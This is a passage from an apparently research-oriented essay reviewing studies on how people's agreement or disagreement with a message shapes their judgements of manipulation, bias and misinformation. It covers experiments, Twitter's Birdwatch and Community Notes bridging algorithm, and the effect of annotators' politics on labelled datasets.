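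Many philosophers regard covertness as a mark of manipulation, but ordinary people may not. In *Social Influence across conversational contexts* (Muir, Dewdney and colleagues, 2025), 164 people in the UK rated 42 conversational techniques. They saw the persuasive techniques as covert and the manipulative or coercive ones as overt, the reverse of what the researchers had predicted. Perhaps people think of manipulation mainly when they notice someone doing it. If so, raters will seldom flag a technique that works unnoticed, whether or not they agree with the conclusion.

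### An economist who wants a job

The best evidence for separating noticing an ulterior motive from reacting to it comes from three studies in *Recognizing and Trusting Persuasion Agents* (Grillo and Pizzutti, 2021). *Persuasive messages with ulterior motives are more effective* (Solis-Moreira, 2020) describes the first, which used the victory of a far-right candidate in Brazil's 2018 presidential election. Brazilians gave their views on the new president's economic policy and then read an economist's praise for it. Some also learned that the economist was interested in a government job.

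Knowing that the economist was interested in a job reduced trust in him among participants who disliked the policy, but not among those who liked it. A general difference between the two groups, such as the president's supporters being more trusting people, wouldn't easily explain this.

In the second study, participants played customers buying a Lenovo laptop from a salesperson. They were more likely to suspect an ulterior motive when the salesperson said nothing negative about the laptop. Among those who suspected one, people who already liked Lenovo laptops trusted the salesperson more than people who didn't. Grillo and Pizzutti conclude from their studies that prior attitudes affected whether people held an ulterior motive against the speaker, but not their ability to detect cues of one.

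Grillo and Pizzutti attribute this difference in trust to self-integrity, roughly a person's sense of being sensible and decent. Distrusting someone who agrees with you casts some doubt on your own opinion, so you overlook the motive. But there is a less psychological explanation. Someone who thinks the policy is good can explain the economist's praise by the policy's merits. Someone who thinks it's bad needs another reason why an expert would praise it, and the economist's job is an obvious one. Both readers could be reasoning properly from different beliefs. Grillo and Pizzutti's third study supports the role of self-integrity, but some of the difference could still come from this kind of inference.

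The result on detection also has limits. The researchers told some participants about the job, and a salesperson's wish to sell a laptop is obvious. Stance might matter more when the signs are subtle. The participants also rated trustworthiness, not manipulation. Someone who trusts the economist would probably hesitate to call him manipulative, but the researchers didn't ask about that.

### Worse motives for the other side

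In *On Attributing Negative Motives to Others Who Disagree With Our Opinions*, Reeder, Pryor and colleagues (2005) asked Americans and Canadians why President George W. Bush had started the war in Iraq. Opponents of the war attributed more selfish motives to him than supporters did.

This result alone is weak evidence of bias, because somebody who believed from the start that Bush wanted Iraq's oil had a good reason to oppose the war. The result also concerns only one side's leader, so it has the same problem as a study that tests only the leaflet in favour of the cameras. War opponents might have been more cynical about politicians in general.

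A further study was better in this respect because respondents rated the motives of ordinary citizens with views on the war. According to a Washington Post article quoted in Overcoming Bias' *None Evil or All Evil?*, supporters and opponents of the war again had the same bias, with each side thinking that people who agreed with them acted on principle and that people who disagreed acted out of narrow self-interest. Since both sides did this, opponents' greater cynicism can't be the whole explanation.

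The fourth study found the bias on other issues, including abortion and gay marriage. According to the summary reprinted in *Are people who disagree with you inherently evil?*, it appeared mainly among respondents who were highly involved in the issue. This fits the UPS strike study and Taber and Lodge's results, and suggests that raters with mild opinions may not think especially badly of an opponent's motives.

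Waytz and his co-authors (2014) randomly assigned 285 American Democrats and Republicans to rate either their own party's motives for engaging in conflict or the other party's. Participants thought their own party was motivated more by love of its own side than by hatred, and they thought the opposite about the other party. In a later experiment, offering people money for accurate answers reduced this bias. As in Bullock and Lenz's surveys, the money may have discouraged people from giving answers they didn't believe in order to support their party, or it may just have made them think harder.

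People may also assume the worst of everyone. In *The Worst-Motive Fallacy*, Walmsley and O'Madagain gave 323 participants stories about characters with several possible motives, and the participants expected the characters to act on the worst one. This habit would raise suspicion of both leaflets about the cameras. It would contribute to a difference in suspicion between the two sides only if raters could more easily think of a bad motive for the side they reject, which is plausible.

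### Bias without bad faith

*When Disagreement Gets Ugly* (Kennedy and Pronin, 2008) examines accusations of bias, which are milder than accusations of manipulation. In one experiment, described in Psychology in Action's *Biased About Biases*, participants read a university president's explanation of her position on affirmative action (policies that favour disadvantaged groups, for example in admissions). The more they disagreed with her, the more biased they thought she was. The researchers also varied how extreme her position was, but this had no significant effect on how biased she seemed, so participants weren't just treating an extreme opinion as a sign of bias.

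The usual explanation is naive realism, which Pronin favours in *Objectivity in the Eye of the Beholder*. People assume they see the world as it is, so they conclude that anyone who has the same information and still disagrees must be failing to see it properly. This inference is weak for the same reason as inferring a dishonest method from a false conclusion.

Other participants had to deal with a US senator who opposed them on an issue they cared about. Most preferred to cooperate, but less strongly when a psychological profile portrayed the senator as prone to bias. Participants who saw this profile were also more willing to attack the senator's credibility and less willing to listen. A rater who thinks a writer is biased might similarly call the writer's message manipulative.

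However, a biased writer can still be honest. A father who insists that his daughter is the best singer in the choir is biased, but he isn't trying to trick anyone. Wallace, Wegener and Petty (2020) argue in *When Sources Honestly Provide Their Biased Opinion* that people treat bias and untrustworthiness as separate. On theories that define manipulation by what the influencer believes, sincere bias is a defence. A rater who thinks the other side's campaigners are deluded might therefore be less likely to call them manipulative than one who thinks they are lying. Kennedy and Pronin's results show that disagreement makes people suspect the other person's judgement, which is different from suspecting their intentions.

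### Outreach from a campaign on the other side

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, tested how people react when they know in advance that a campaign wants to persuade them. In February and March 2026, they surveyed 1,800 people in the US and 1,800 in the UK. Participants named a political or social issue that mattered to them, then read about a campaign that wanted to talk to them about it. The campaign's stated aim was either to inform or to persuade, and the conversation would be with either a human or an AI chatbot. About 450 people in each country read each of the four versions.

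The table shows how many points each feature added to or took off the average rating. Nearly all the questions used 7-point scales.

| | Persuasive, not informational: US | Persuasive, not informational: UK | AI, not human: US | AI, not human: UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat to freedom | +0.87 | +0.79 | +0.19 | +0.27 |
| Acceptability | −0.50 | −0.57 | −0.58 | −0.55 |
| Positive impact | −0.30 | −0.31 | −0.44 | −0.31 |
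| Intention to avoid future campaigns | +0.42 | +0.56 | +0.38 | +0.50 |
| Negative view of the organisation | +0.38 | +0.40 | +0.55 | +0.48 |
| Willingness to take part | −0.18* | −0.23 | +0.02* | −0.03* |

\* Not statistically significant.

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call these effects a persuasion penalty and an AI penalty. The first row is the most relevant to manipulation because its questions come from a scale by Dillard and Shen (2005), whose original version includes the statement that a message tried to manipulate the reader. Describing the outreach as persuasive raised this rating by about half a standard deviation in both countries, while an AI messenger raised it by only 0.11 in the US and 0.17 in the UK.

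Yet the two features reduced acceptability by about the same amount. Feeling pushed doesn't seem to be the main reason people object to a campaigning chatbot. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think it breaks a norm about who should do political persuasion. An analysis they hadn't planned in advance supports this, since the AI penalty was larger than the persuasion penalty on the statement "This kind of outreach is not how campaigns should operate". So a rater could condemn a message without seeing much of a threat in it.

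They had expected a chatbot with persuasive aims to provoke a stronger reaction than the two penalties added together, but in the US the penalties roughly added up, and in the UK they partly overlapped on four of the six outcomes. From the published coefficients, an AI messenger lowered the UK ratings of positive impact by about 0.5 points when the outreach was informational (0.31 + 0.39/2) but only about 0.1 when it was persuasive (0.31 − 0.39/2), because people who already disliked the outreach had less goodwill to lose.

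Every version in the study said that the campaign "takes a position that is different from yours". The penalties therefore show how people react to outreach from a campaign they disagree with, but not whether they would react differently if they agreed. Supporters of a campaign might mind its persuasive aims just as much, though reactance theory and the Brazilian results both suggest that they would mind less. Testing this would take four more versions in which the campaign agrees with the respondent, and about 3,600 people per country at the same group size.

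The study's closest measure of stance is a question about feelings towards people with opposing opinions. In the US, respondents with warmer feelings towards such people showed a smaller AI penalty on four outcomes, including acceptability. In the UK, none of these differences was significant. Dislike of the other side may make some Americans harsher towards its chatbots in particular, but because feelings weren't randomly assigned, other differences between respondents could explain the US result.

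### What stance seems to change

Of the three parts of the judgement, detection seems the least affected by disagreement, at least when it means noticing that somebody wants to persuade you. Grillo and Pizzutti's participants noticed this regardless of their attitudes. Detecting a specific fault in a message takes effort, though, and Edwards and Smith's students put in more of it when they rejected the conclusion.

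People attribute different motives to others depending on whether they agree with them, and Reeder's and Waytz's studies show this most directly. It is less clear how much of the difference is bias, because beliefs about motives can also cause disagreement. The climate sceptics in Dekker's survey showed that people can have a low opinion of somebody's methods without calling them manipulative.

The best evidence that disagreement affects condemnation is that people who recognised the same ulterior motive trusted the speaker more when they agreed with him. Tannenbaum's nudge experiments also suggest this effect. *Fair's Fair*, a paper on how people judge campaign rhetoric, argues that studies that omit the sponsoring party will misrepresent what people consider fair in a real election.

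Raters' agreement or disagreement with a message therefore probably affects what motives they attribute to the writer, and whether they object, more than whether they notice the attempt to persuade. No study here measured all three for the same message, so the relative sizes of these effects are unknown. A questionnaire could measure them by asking separately whether the writer is trying to change readers' minds, what the writer hopes to gain, and whether the method would be acceptable from someone the rater agrees with.

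## Partisan fact-checkers on Twitter and X

In most of the experiments so far, researchers chose what people would judge. On social media, people choose which posts to challenge, and their politics can affect that choice as well as their verdict.

In January 2021 Twitter (now X) started a pilot called Birdwatch. Volunteers could mark a tweet as "misinformed or potentially misleading" and write a note explaining why, and other volunteers rated how helpful the note was. Twitter didn't ask about manipulation, but "misleading" is closer to it than "false" is, because people can mislead others with true statements, as Anna did when she talked to Bob about abortion.

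Allen, Martel and Rand (2022), in *Birds of a Feather Don't Fact-Check Each Other*, analysed 4,910 notes by 1,092 participants and 28,276 helpfulness ratings by 2,359 participants from the pilot up to June 2021. Participants were more likely to call a tweet misleading or a note unhelpful if its author was on the other political side.

The researchers also tried to predict these judgements from the content of the tweet or note, and separately from its context, chiefly the politics of the people involved. Context predicted both kinds of judgement far better. Participants may still have considered what they read, because a computer can easily record which side two people are on but has much more difficulty detecting from a tweet's wording whether it is misleading.

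The note ratings are also a little ambiguous. Participants mostly wrote notes against the other side's tweets, so a Republican who rates a Democrat's note is usually rating a criticism of a fellow Republican. The rater may be defending the tweet, regardless of who wrote the note.

### Choosing tweets and judging them

Suppose Democrats and Republicans each post 100 tweets, and 20 on each side are misleading. A Republican volunteer judges every tweet she checks correctly, but she checks 50 of the Democrats' tweets and only 5 of the Republicans'. On average, she will flag 10 Democratic tweets and 1 Republican tweet. About 91% of her flags are on Democratic tweets, although she holds both sides to the same standard.

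Her choice of tweets is biased, and Democrats could fairly complain about it, but it isn't a stance gap. The number of flags alone isn't enough to distinguish biased selection from a stance gap.

Biased volunteers can still be right. Professional fact-checkers examined 57 of the flagged Birdwatch tweets, and at least one of them agreed that the tweet was misleading in 86% of cases. This test is lenient because it requires only one fact-checker to agree. If two fact-checkers independently labeled 60% of tweets misleading at random, about 84% of the tweets would get that label from at least one of them (1 − 0.4²).

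Martel, Allen and colleagues, in *Harnessing Partisan Motives to Combat Misinformation*, used a larger sample of 461 flagged tweets from the same pilot. The fact-checkers agreed with 79.4% of the flags. The sample favoured tweets that had attracted several notes, which were probably worse than average. The researchers inferred each volunteer's politics from the accounts they followed, and asked online workers which party each tweet favoured. The flags divide as follows:

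| | Misleading, according to fact-checkers | Not misleading |
|---|---|---|
| Uncongenial to the volunteer | 67.1% | 16.2% |
| Congenial to the volunteer | 11.8% | 4.8% |

Five out of six flags were on uncongenial tweets. The fact-checkers agreed with 81% of these flags (67.1 / 83.3) and 71% of those on congenial tweets (11.8 / 16.6). If volunteers had used a lower threshold for uncongenial tweets, more of those flags would probably have been mistaken, so this suggests that the imbalance comes largely from what volunteers chose to check. The evidence isn't conclusive, because people may mostly see the other side's worst tweets, which their friends share in outrage, and even a volunteer who flagged too readily would usually be right about those. There is also no record of the tweets that volunteers read but didn't flag, so their sensitivity and criterion can't be calculated.

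Martel and colleagues also showed 2,380 Americans the same page of 80 headlines in a survey and asked them to flag any that seemed false or misleading and give a written reason. Twenty were entertainment stories. The other 60 were political, with equal numbers of true and false headlines favouring each party.

In the published estimates, the odds of a flag were higher for uncongenial headlines than for congenial ones, by about 26% when the headlines were false and about 24% when they were true. Falsehood had a much larger effect, multiplying the odds by nearly five. As in Gampa's logic experiments, disagreement increased correct and mistaken objections by about the same factor, so it seems to lower the threshold for objecting rather than sharpen judgement.

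When people see the same headlines, the stance gap is modest, whereas on Birdwatch, flags on uncongenial tweets outnumbered other flags five to one. Most of the difference is probably because Birdwatch users choose which tweets to rate. Part of it may be that people who volunteer to check tweets are more political than people who fill in surveys. Survey participants also had some choice, because they could scroll past a headline to avoid writing an explanation.

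Keen partisans wrote most of the correct flags in both studies. In the survey, the more politically motivated half wrote 10,259 flags, 77% of them on false headlines, while the other half wrote 5,305, 61.5% of them on false headlines. In the checked Birdwatch sample, the more extreme half of the volunteers were no more accurate than the rest (both about 79%), but they wrote two thirds of the correct flags. Martel and colleagues conclude that platforms shouldn't discourage keen partisans. Of the volunteers Twitter accepted into the pilot, 74% never wrote a note. These results support the idea that raters who dislike a conclusion can be useful as a first screen, as long as someone else makes the final decision.

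### Lay crowds and random assignment

Assigning items at random prevents raters from choosing what they rate. In *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021) used 207 articles supplied by Facebook, whose software had flagged many of them as likely to be misleading. Each of 1,128 Americans recruited through Mechanical Turk rated 20 random articles after reading only the headline and opening lines. The researchers averaged each participant's answers to seven questions about an article's accuracy. Three professional fact-checkers researched all 207 articles.

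The professionals' ratings correlated with one another at 0.62 on average. The average rating of 22 laypeople, half Democrats and half Republicans, correlated with the professionals' average at 0.66 when the laypeople also saw who had published the article. A crowd of 26 rated an article the professionals considered true higher than one they didn't 86% of the time.

Allen and colleagues describe this as matching the fact-checkers, which is slightly generous. The average of three people's ratings is less noisy than one person's, so it is easier to correlate with. A fourth professional who agreed with the other three as well as they agreed with each other would correlate with their average at about 0.72. Still, 0.66 is impressive for people who spent about 36 seconds on each article and did no research.

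Individual participants often misjudged articles, but many of their errors cancelled out when their ratings were averaged. All-Democrat crowds agreed with the fact-checkers more than all-Republican crowds did, but not significantly more than mixed crowds did.

Allen and colleagues warn that if one side greatly outnumbers the other, the majority could certify falsehoods about the minority. They also warn that their result might not carry over to Birdwatch, where participants choose what to rate. Experts and laypeople agree less about manipulation, as Google DeepMind's borderline cases showed, so a balanced crowd might also do worse at judging it.

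### How Community Notes combines ratings

*Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (Bertani, Mohammadi and Yasseri, 2026) reports that under Birdwatch's original majority rule, a note counted as helpful if at least 84% of its raters said so. A group of like-minded volunteers could thus get a note published on their own. On 28 February 2022, Twitter replaced this rule with a bridging algorithm, which rewards agreement between people who usually disagree. The system is now called Community Notes. Meta's *Community Notes* describes a similar feature that the company uses on Facebook, Instagram and Threads instead of outside fact-checkers.

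The algorithm counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating with this formula:

predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤ × fₙ

- μ is the general mean, the same for every rating.
- iᵤ is the rater's term, which is high for people who call most notes helpful.
- iₙ is the note's own term, meaning how helpful people find it after allowing for their viewpoints.
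- fᵤ and fₙ are the viewpoint factors of the rater and the note. Their product is positive when the two are on the same side of zero, and negative when they are on opposite sides.

Nobody enters anyone's politics into the system. A computer adjusts all these numbers until the predictions fit the real ratings as closely as possible, and raters who judge the same notes alike end up with similar factors. The fitting procedure penalises large numbers, and the penalty is five times heavier on a note's own term (0.15) than on its viewpoint factor (0.03) (Andreou and Sirivianos, *Two Fault Lines*, 2026). When shared politics could explain a note's popularity, the procedure therefore mostly attributes that popularity to politics. X publishes the note if its own term reaches 0.40.

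In an invented example, three notes get 20 ratings each. The general mean is 0.3, and all raters are equally generous, so their own terms are zero. The viewpoint factor is −1 for raters on the left and +1 for raters on the right.

| | Left-wing raters who say "helpful" | Right-wing raters who say "helpful" | Viewpoint factor | Note's own term | Majority rule | Bridging rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
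| Note A | 18 of 18 | 0 of 2 | −0.50 | 0.20 | Published | Hidden |
| Note B | 8 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 0.00 | 0.50 | Hidden | Published |
| Note C | 20 of 20 | No ratings | −0.58 | 0.12 | Published | Hidden |

Note A has 90% approval, but only from the left. The formula gives left-wing raters 0.3 + 0.2 + (−1 × −0.5) = 1 and right-wing raters 0.3 + 0.2 + (1 × −0.5) = 0, which fits every rating exactly. The viewpoint factor has absorbed the one-sided approval, and the note's own term is too low for publication. Note B has less approval overall but gets it from both sides. (The penalty hardly changes these two results, so the figures ignore it.)

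For Note C, any pair of numbers would fit as long as the own term minus the viewpoint factor equals 0.7. The model uses the pair with the smallest penalty, in which the viewpoint factor is five times the size of the own term, so the own term is only 0.7 / 6 = 0.12. A note without ratings from the right can therefore get little credit for appealing to everyone.

For Note A, the general mean and the note's own term add up to 0.5, halfway between the left's unanimous approval and the right's unanimous rejection, although nine times as many left-wing raters rated it. In effect, the algorithm scores the note as if equal numbers from each side had rated it. AI companies could combine their raters' judgements in a similar way. But the algorithm can't correct for which tweets people choose to check, because a tweet that nobody checks gets no note.

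The current system also requires a note to have at least five ratings before it can get a label, and a rater's ratings count only after they have submitted at least ten. It drops raters who stray too far from the consensus. According to Andreou and Sirivianos, a note's viewpoint factor must lie between −0.5 and 0.5, and X runs additional versions of the model for particular topics and groups of raters.

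### Whether the new rule changed the raters

Volunteers might rate differently if they know that one-sided approval counts for little, and Twitter used a banner to tell them about this change. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the months before and after it. Contributors' viewpoint factors became less clearly divided into two camps, including among people who took part in both periods.

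The share of negative interactions between contributors rose from 32% to 39%, but these interactions followed partisan lines less closely than before. Bertani and colleagues suggest that this is partly because volunteers earn the right to write notes by giving ratings that match the eventual consensus. Finding an obvious flaw and rating a note unhelpful is often easier than confirming that its sources support it. The incentive to match the consensus may reduce partisan rating, but it also rewards people for guessing how others will rate.

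There was no control group, and the platform and its users changed in other ways over the same months, so the new rule may not be the cause. There is also little evidence that the notes improved. Ten outside evaluators scored 160 notes. Those from after the change averaged 28.8, compared with 15.5 for earlier ones, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.155).

### Why Republicans' posts get more notes

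Renault, Mosleh and Rand (2025), in *Republicans are flagged more often than Democrats for sharing misinformation*, examined 218,382 English-language notes written between January 2023 and June 2024. Of these notes, 60% were proposed on posts by Republicans and 40% on posts by Democrats. Of the notes on Republicans' posts, 10.41% received the "helpful" status that leads to publication, compared with 6.78% of those on Democrats' posts. Republicans' posts therefore received 2.3 times as many published notes as Democrats' posts.

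Democrats flagging their opponents more often could explain the difference in proposals, and the opinion site Science 2.0 raises the possibility of "political gamesmanship". But this is a poor explanation of the success rates, because a note normally needs support from both camps. Of the 1,011 notes that contributors proposed on Joe Biden's posts, for instance, only 13 became "helpful". If Democrats were submitting many weak complaints, notes against Republicans should have failed more often than notes against Democrats, but they failed less often.

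Renault and colleagues also checked whether Republicans just post more. In a random sample of 474,394 English-language posts, Democrats posted more than Republicans, although the gap had narrowed considerably since Elon Musk bought the platform. The researchers conclude that Republicans share more misleading content and that rater bias cannot explain the result.

The second claim is too strong. A note's success depends on its quality as well as on the post, and Martel and colleagues found that Republican volunteers in the 2021 pilot agreed with professional fact-checkers less often than Democratic volunteers did. If Republicans write weaker notes against Democrats, those notes will fail more often even when the posts deserve them. Republican raters might also be more willing than Democratic raters to accept criticism of their own side, which would have the same effect. The study doesn't rule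 out either possibility. A real difference between the two sides' posts is still the most likely main explanation, since earlier research with professional fact-checkers supports it. But those fact-checkers may lean left themselves, which is why Renault and colleagues wanted a different test.

### Correct notes that stay hidden

The bridging rule keeps most notes from appearing. A study by the Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas found that more than 90% of the 1.76 million notes written up to March 2025 remained unpublished (reported in Fortune, 2025). Many were presumably wrong or unnecessary, but some were correct and went unpublished because they divided the raters.

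The official statistics list most unpublished notes as "Needs More Ratings". *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a report from the American think tank R Street, explains that this status covers two groups. Some notes have had too few readers. Others may have dozens of ratings, but the system blocked them because the early ratings split sharply along ideological lines.

A shortage of ratings can by itself cause the Community Notes algorithm to suppress many helpful notes. *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation* (2025) reports simulations in which the algorithm suppressed only about 1% of helpful notes when every rater rated every note. With larger, more realistic populations, in which each person rated only some of the notes, it suppressed more than 40% under every condition. The raters were simulated, so the exact figures may not apply to X.

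Community Notes works least well on divisive subjects. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2026), in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*, compared the system's viewpoint factor with separate measures of ideology in 13 countries. They conclude that the algorithm leaves polarising posts without notes, including around elections, because it captures political divisions well. If one party's supporters reject every correction of a false claim about vote-counting, the corrections stay hidden.

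Divisions other than politics also matter. Andreou and Sirivianos refitted the model to 212.9 million ratings with two viewpoint factors instead of one. The first matched left and right, and they interpret the second as trust in institutions such as health agencies and mainstream news outlets. Among notes with at least 100 ratings that hardly divided people politically, X had published 71.5% of those that also hardly divided people on the second factor, but only 11.7% of those that divided them most on it. Some of the unpublished notes may have been less helpful. But when two conservatives who disagree about whether to trust health agencies both approve of a note, they have bridged a real disagreement that a model with one factor can't measure.

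A note can also disappear after publication. The Columbia Journalism Review describes a note that refuted a claim about Jacqueline Kennedy and methamphetamine and reached "helpful" status in about three hours. The account behind the claim then asked its more than 160,000 Telegram subscribers to rate the note unhelpful, and about a day later the note had lost its status. A small group also holds most of the power to block notes. *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) shows that a few very active users supply a disproportionate share of the ratings and are considerably more polarised than contributors in general.

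A bridging rule for manipulation would have the same weakness. If supporters and opponents of police cameras each excused their own side's leaflet, neither leaflet would get a published warning, even though both use fear to win parents' votes. The rule protects people from one-sided accusations, but it also lets either side block accurate ones.

X now lets AI systems write notes as well. Between September 2025 and March 2026, R Street counted 31,464 notes by 24 AI accounts, or 7.4% of all notes. Raters found 18.0% of these helpful enough for publication, more than double the rate for human writers. This may be because the AI systems word their notes more neutrally or pick posts that are easier to correct. In February 2026, X also began having AI draft a note whenever an existing contributor requests one. Contributors then rate the draft and help revise it (Engadget, *X's latest Community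 Notes experiment allows AI to write the first draft*). Li, De and colleagues (2025) argue in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* that people should still decide which notes to show. AI can then supply more notes, but a correct note on a divisive post still needs approval from people who would rather not see it.

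## Annotators' politics in labelled text datasets

Volunteers on X choose which posts to check, while people who label text for a dataset usually work through whatever the researchers give them, often for pay and with a written definition of what to look for. That should leave less room for politics to affect the labels. It is hard to tell whether it does, because dataset makers often don't ask annotators about their politics, and those who do don't always make the comparison that would reveal a stance gap.

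### Adding a party's name

Political scientists often have people, known as coders, read election manifestos and record the position each sentence takes. *The Impact of Party Cues on Manual Coding of Political Texts* (Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer, 2017) tested whether coders judge only the sentence. Ten coders each marked 200 statements on immigration from Austrian manifestos as positive, negative or neutral. The researchers randomly attributed the statements to the Greens, the centre-left SPÖ, the centre-right ÖVP or the radical-right FPÖ, and left about a fifth without a party's name.

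Only the parties at the two ends made a difference. Coders read a statement as more favourable to immigration when it carried the Greens' name (an effect of 0.63) and as less favourable when it carried the FPÖ's (−0.46). The effects of the two mainstream parties were close to zero. (The abstract describes the FPÖ effect the other way round, but this looks like a slip, because the estimates in Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer's appendix clearly point towards "negative".)

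These figures come from an ordered probit model. Much like signal detection theory, it assumes that coders' impressions vary randomly and that thresholds divide them into the three categories. The effects are in standard deviations of that random variation. If a coder has a 50% chance of marking a statement as positive when no party is named, adding the Greens' name raises the chance to about 74%, and adding the FPÖ's name lowers it to about 32%.

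A party's name has much less effect on how coders classify a clear statement. If the chance of "positive" starts at 99%, the FPÖ's name lowers it only to about 97%. Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer conclude that coders rely on the party's name when a statement is ambiguous. One of their sentences translates as "Immigration will be clearly regulated", which almost any party could have written. In the appendix, the names' push was not reliably stronger for ambiguous statements than for clear ones. The names probably mattered more for ambiguous statements because those are close to the line between two categories.

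The experiment compared party names, not the coders' own opinions, so it doesn't show a stance gap. Ten coders with identical politics could have produced the same result. Relying on the party name may not be a mistake, because someone who knows that the Greens welcome immigration can sensibly guess what they mean by "regulated". But a rater who distrusts the campaign behind a leaflet could interpret unclear wording in the same way and assume the worst. *Bias in LLMs as Annotators* (2024) repeated the experiment with language models and found that the names of the mainstream parties affected their labels too.

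### Opposite biases that cancel out

Some datasets record their annotators' politics. In *DpgMedia2019* (Yeh, Loni and colleagues, 2019), 3,926 subscribers to Dutch newspapers rated how biased 1,536 articles were and placed themselves on a scale from extreme left to extreme right. About 47% said they were on the left, 33% in the middle and 19% on the right.

Yeh and colleagues found no significant difference between political groups in how often they called articles partisan. Only the extreme right stood out, giving fewer such ratings, but it made up 0.14% of the annotators, or about five people.

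This is weak evidence that politics made no difference. Suppose left-wing raters call 40% of right-wing articles biased and 20% of left-wing ones, while right-wing raters do the reverse. With equal numbers of each kind of article, both groups call 30% of all articles biased, even though each group's rate is 20 percentage points higher for articles from the opposing side.

The subscribers also chose which articles to rate, and they had no detailed manual. Yeh and colleagues didn't want to burden them with long instructions, and give this as one reason for the low agreement. Krippendorff's alpha, another measure on which 0 means chance agreement, was 0.14, and rose only to 0.18 after the researchers removed unreliable annotators and articles with too few ratings.

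A newer dataset more closely resembles a paid task with a manual. In *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection*, Wessel, Spinde and colleagues (2026) paid 354 Americans to rate six news articles each. The raters read definitions of four kinds of bias (linguistic, gender, political and context) and rated from 1 to 6 how far they agreed that the article contained each kind. The articles came from 39 outlets across the left, centre and right.

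Wessel and colleagues found that the raters' politics hardly mattered, with an effect within 0.10 points of zero. They used an equivalence test, which can show that an effect is small rather than merely fail to detect one. The result is reassuring if it describes the whole difference between liberals and conservatives, but if it is the effect of one step on their eight-point political scale, people at the two ends could still differ by up to 0.7 points.

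The bigger problem, which also affects the Dutch data, is that this test would detect conservatives who see more bias everywhere, but not conservatives who see more bias in left-wing articles and less in right-wing ones. Finding that second pattern would require testing whether the effect of a rater's politics depends on the article's slant, as Tannenbaum did for nudges with an interaction term. Wessel and colleagues have released all their ratings, so somebody may be able to test for the interaction without collecting new data.

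### Attitudes and toxic language

Annotators' attitudes made a large difference to how they rated posts for toxicity. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), 641 Americans rated how offensive and racist they found 15 posts. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, for example by asking why there is no white history month. Five were in African American English, and five contained swearing that wasn't aimed at anyone.

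Conservatives found the anti-Black posts less offensive than liberals did (a correlation of −0.37) and less racist (−0.44). Scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated more strongly with both ratings (−0.51 and −0.57). But conservatives found the swearing slightly more offensive than liberals did (0.17), so they weren't more lenient in general.

The racist-beliefs scale is fairly close to a measure of stance. It includes a question about whether racial inequality exists, and someone who denies it will probably have some sympathy with the post about white history month. But a complaint about mosquito bites that contains swearing has no conclusion to reject. Ratings of the swearing correlated most with traditional values, at 0.25.

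A second study, with 173 annotators and 571 posts, was more like ordinary dataset work. The racist-beliefs scale still predicted lower ratings for anti-Black posts, but political leaning on its own was no longer a significant predictor. In both studies, Sap and colleagues deliberately asked for personal impressions and gave no definition of toxicity. Annotators following a strict manual might differ less.

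In *High Risk of Political Bias in Black Box Emotion Inference Models*, Plisiecki, Lenartowicz and colleagues (2024) found a related problem in their own laboratory's Polish model, which scores how positive a text is from 0 to 100. They gave the model only politicians' names. Names from the Civic Coalition, an opposition alliance, scored about 5.8 points higher than names from the ruling coalition. When the researchers removed texts that mentioned the politicians from the training data and retrained the model, the difference fell to about 1.6 points.

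Plisiecki and colleagues attribute the difference between politicians' names to the annotators' politics. They may be right, but the annotators didn't all share the same views. When the researchers asked 15 of them whether the government should reduce income differences, five agreed, five disagreed and five did neither. People also tend to complain about whoever is in power, so the texts about the ruling coalition may really have been more negative. A politician's party explained more of the difference between names than the average score of the texts mentioning that politician, which counts against this second explanation but doesn't rule it out.

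### What agreement figures leave out

Dataset makers usually defend their labels by reporting how well the annotators agreed. Many use a version of kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose annotators label 100 leaflets, 50 in favour of police cameras and 50 against, with the same tactics on both sides. Two opponents of the cameras flag the same 40 leaflets in favour and the same 10 against. Two supporters flag the same 10 of those 40 leaflets in favour, and the same 40 against, including the 10 that the opponents flagged. Each pair agrees on all 100 leaflets, so each pair's kappa is 1.

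An opponent and a supporter, however, agree on only 40 of the 100 leaflets. Each rater flags half the leaflets, so we would expect 50% agreement by chance, and kappa is (0.4 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = −0.2. A company that hired only the two opponents could report perfect agreement without discovering the 60-point stance gap.

Sap and colleagues mention that the makers of some hate-speech datasets selected annotators for their liberal views. Such annotators may be better at spotting subtle racism, but high agreement among them doesn't show that conservatives would use the labels in the same way.

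Hiring people from both sides helps only if the researchers then compare the sides. With all four annotators from the example, average agreement would be 60% and kappa would be 0.2, about as low as in the Dutch newspaper data, but four careless annotators could get the same result. One person's labels can also be inconsistent. *Beyond Consensus* (2026), a survey of research on annotator disagreement, cites a finding that annotators gave inconsistent answers about 25% of the time across four tasks.

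*Investigating Vaccine Buyer's Remorse* (2026) made part of the comparison needed to test whether raters see manipulation more readily when they disagree with the conclusion. Democrats, Republicans and independents labelled social media comments about COVID-19 vaccination, recording each comment's subject and whether the writer was vaccinated and expressed regret.

| | Democrats and Republicans (kappa) | Democrats and independents (kappa) | Republicans and independents (kappa) | Did labels differ by party? |
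|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | 0.51 | 0.51 | 0.50 | Yes (p < 0.001) |
| Vaccinated | 0.44 | 0.43 | 0.43 | No (p = 0.43) |
| Regret | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.37 | No (p = 0.21) |

The subject label was the only one of the three that the parties used at significantly different rates, even though its kappas were the highest and nearly the same for every pair of parties. Agreement can be decent overall while one group still chooses a category more often than another. Figures for agreement between two Democrats or two Republicans are missing, and they would show whether disagreement between the parties is unusually large. For this kind of problem, Tsirmpas (2026) proposes a statistic that attributes polarised ratings to particular groups of annotators.

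### Naming techniques

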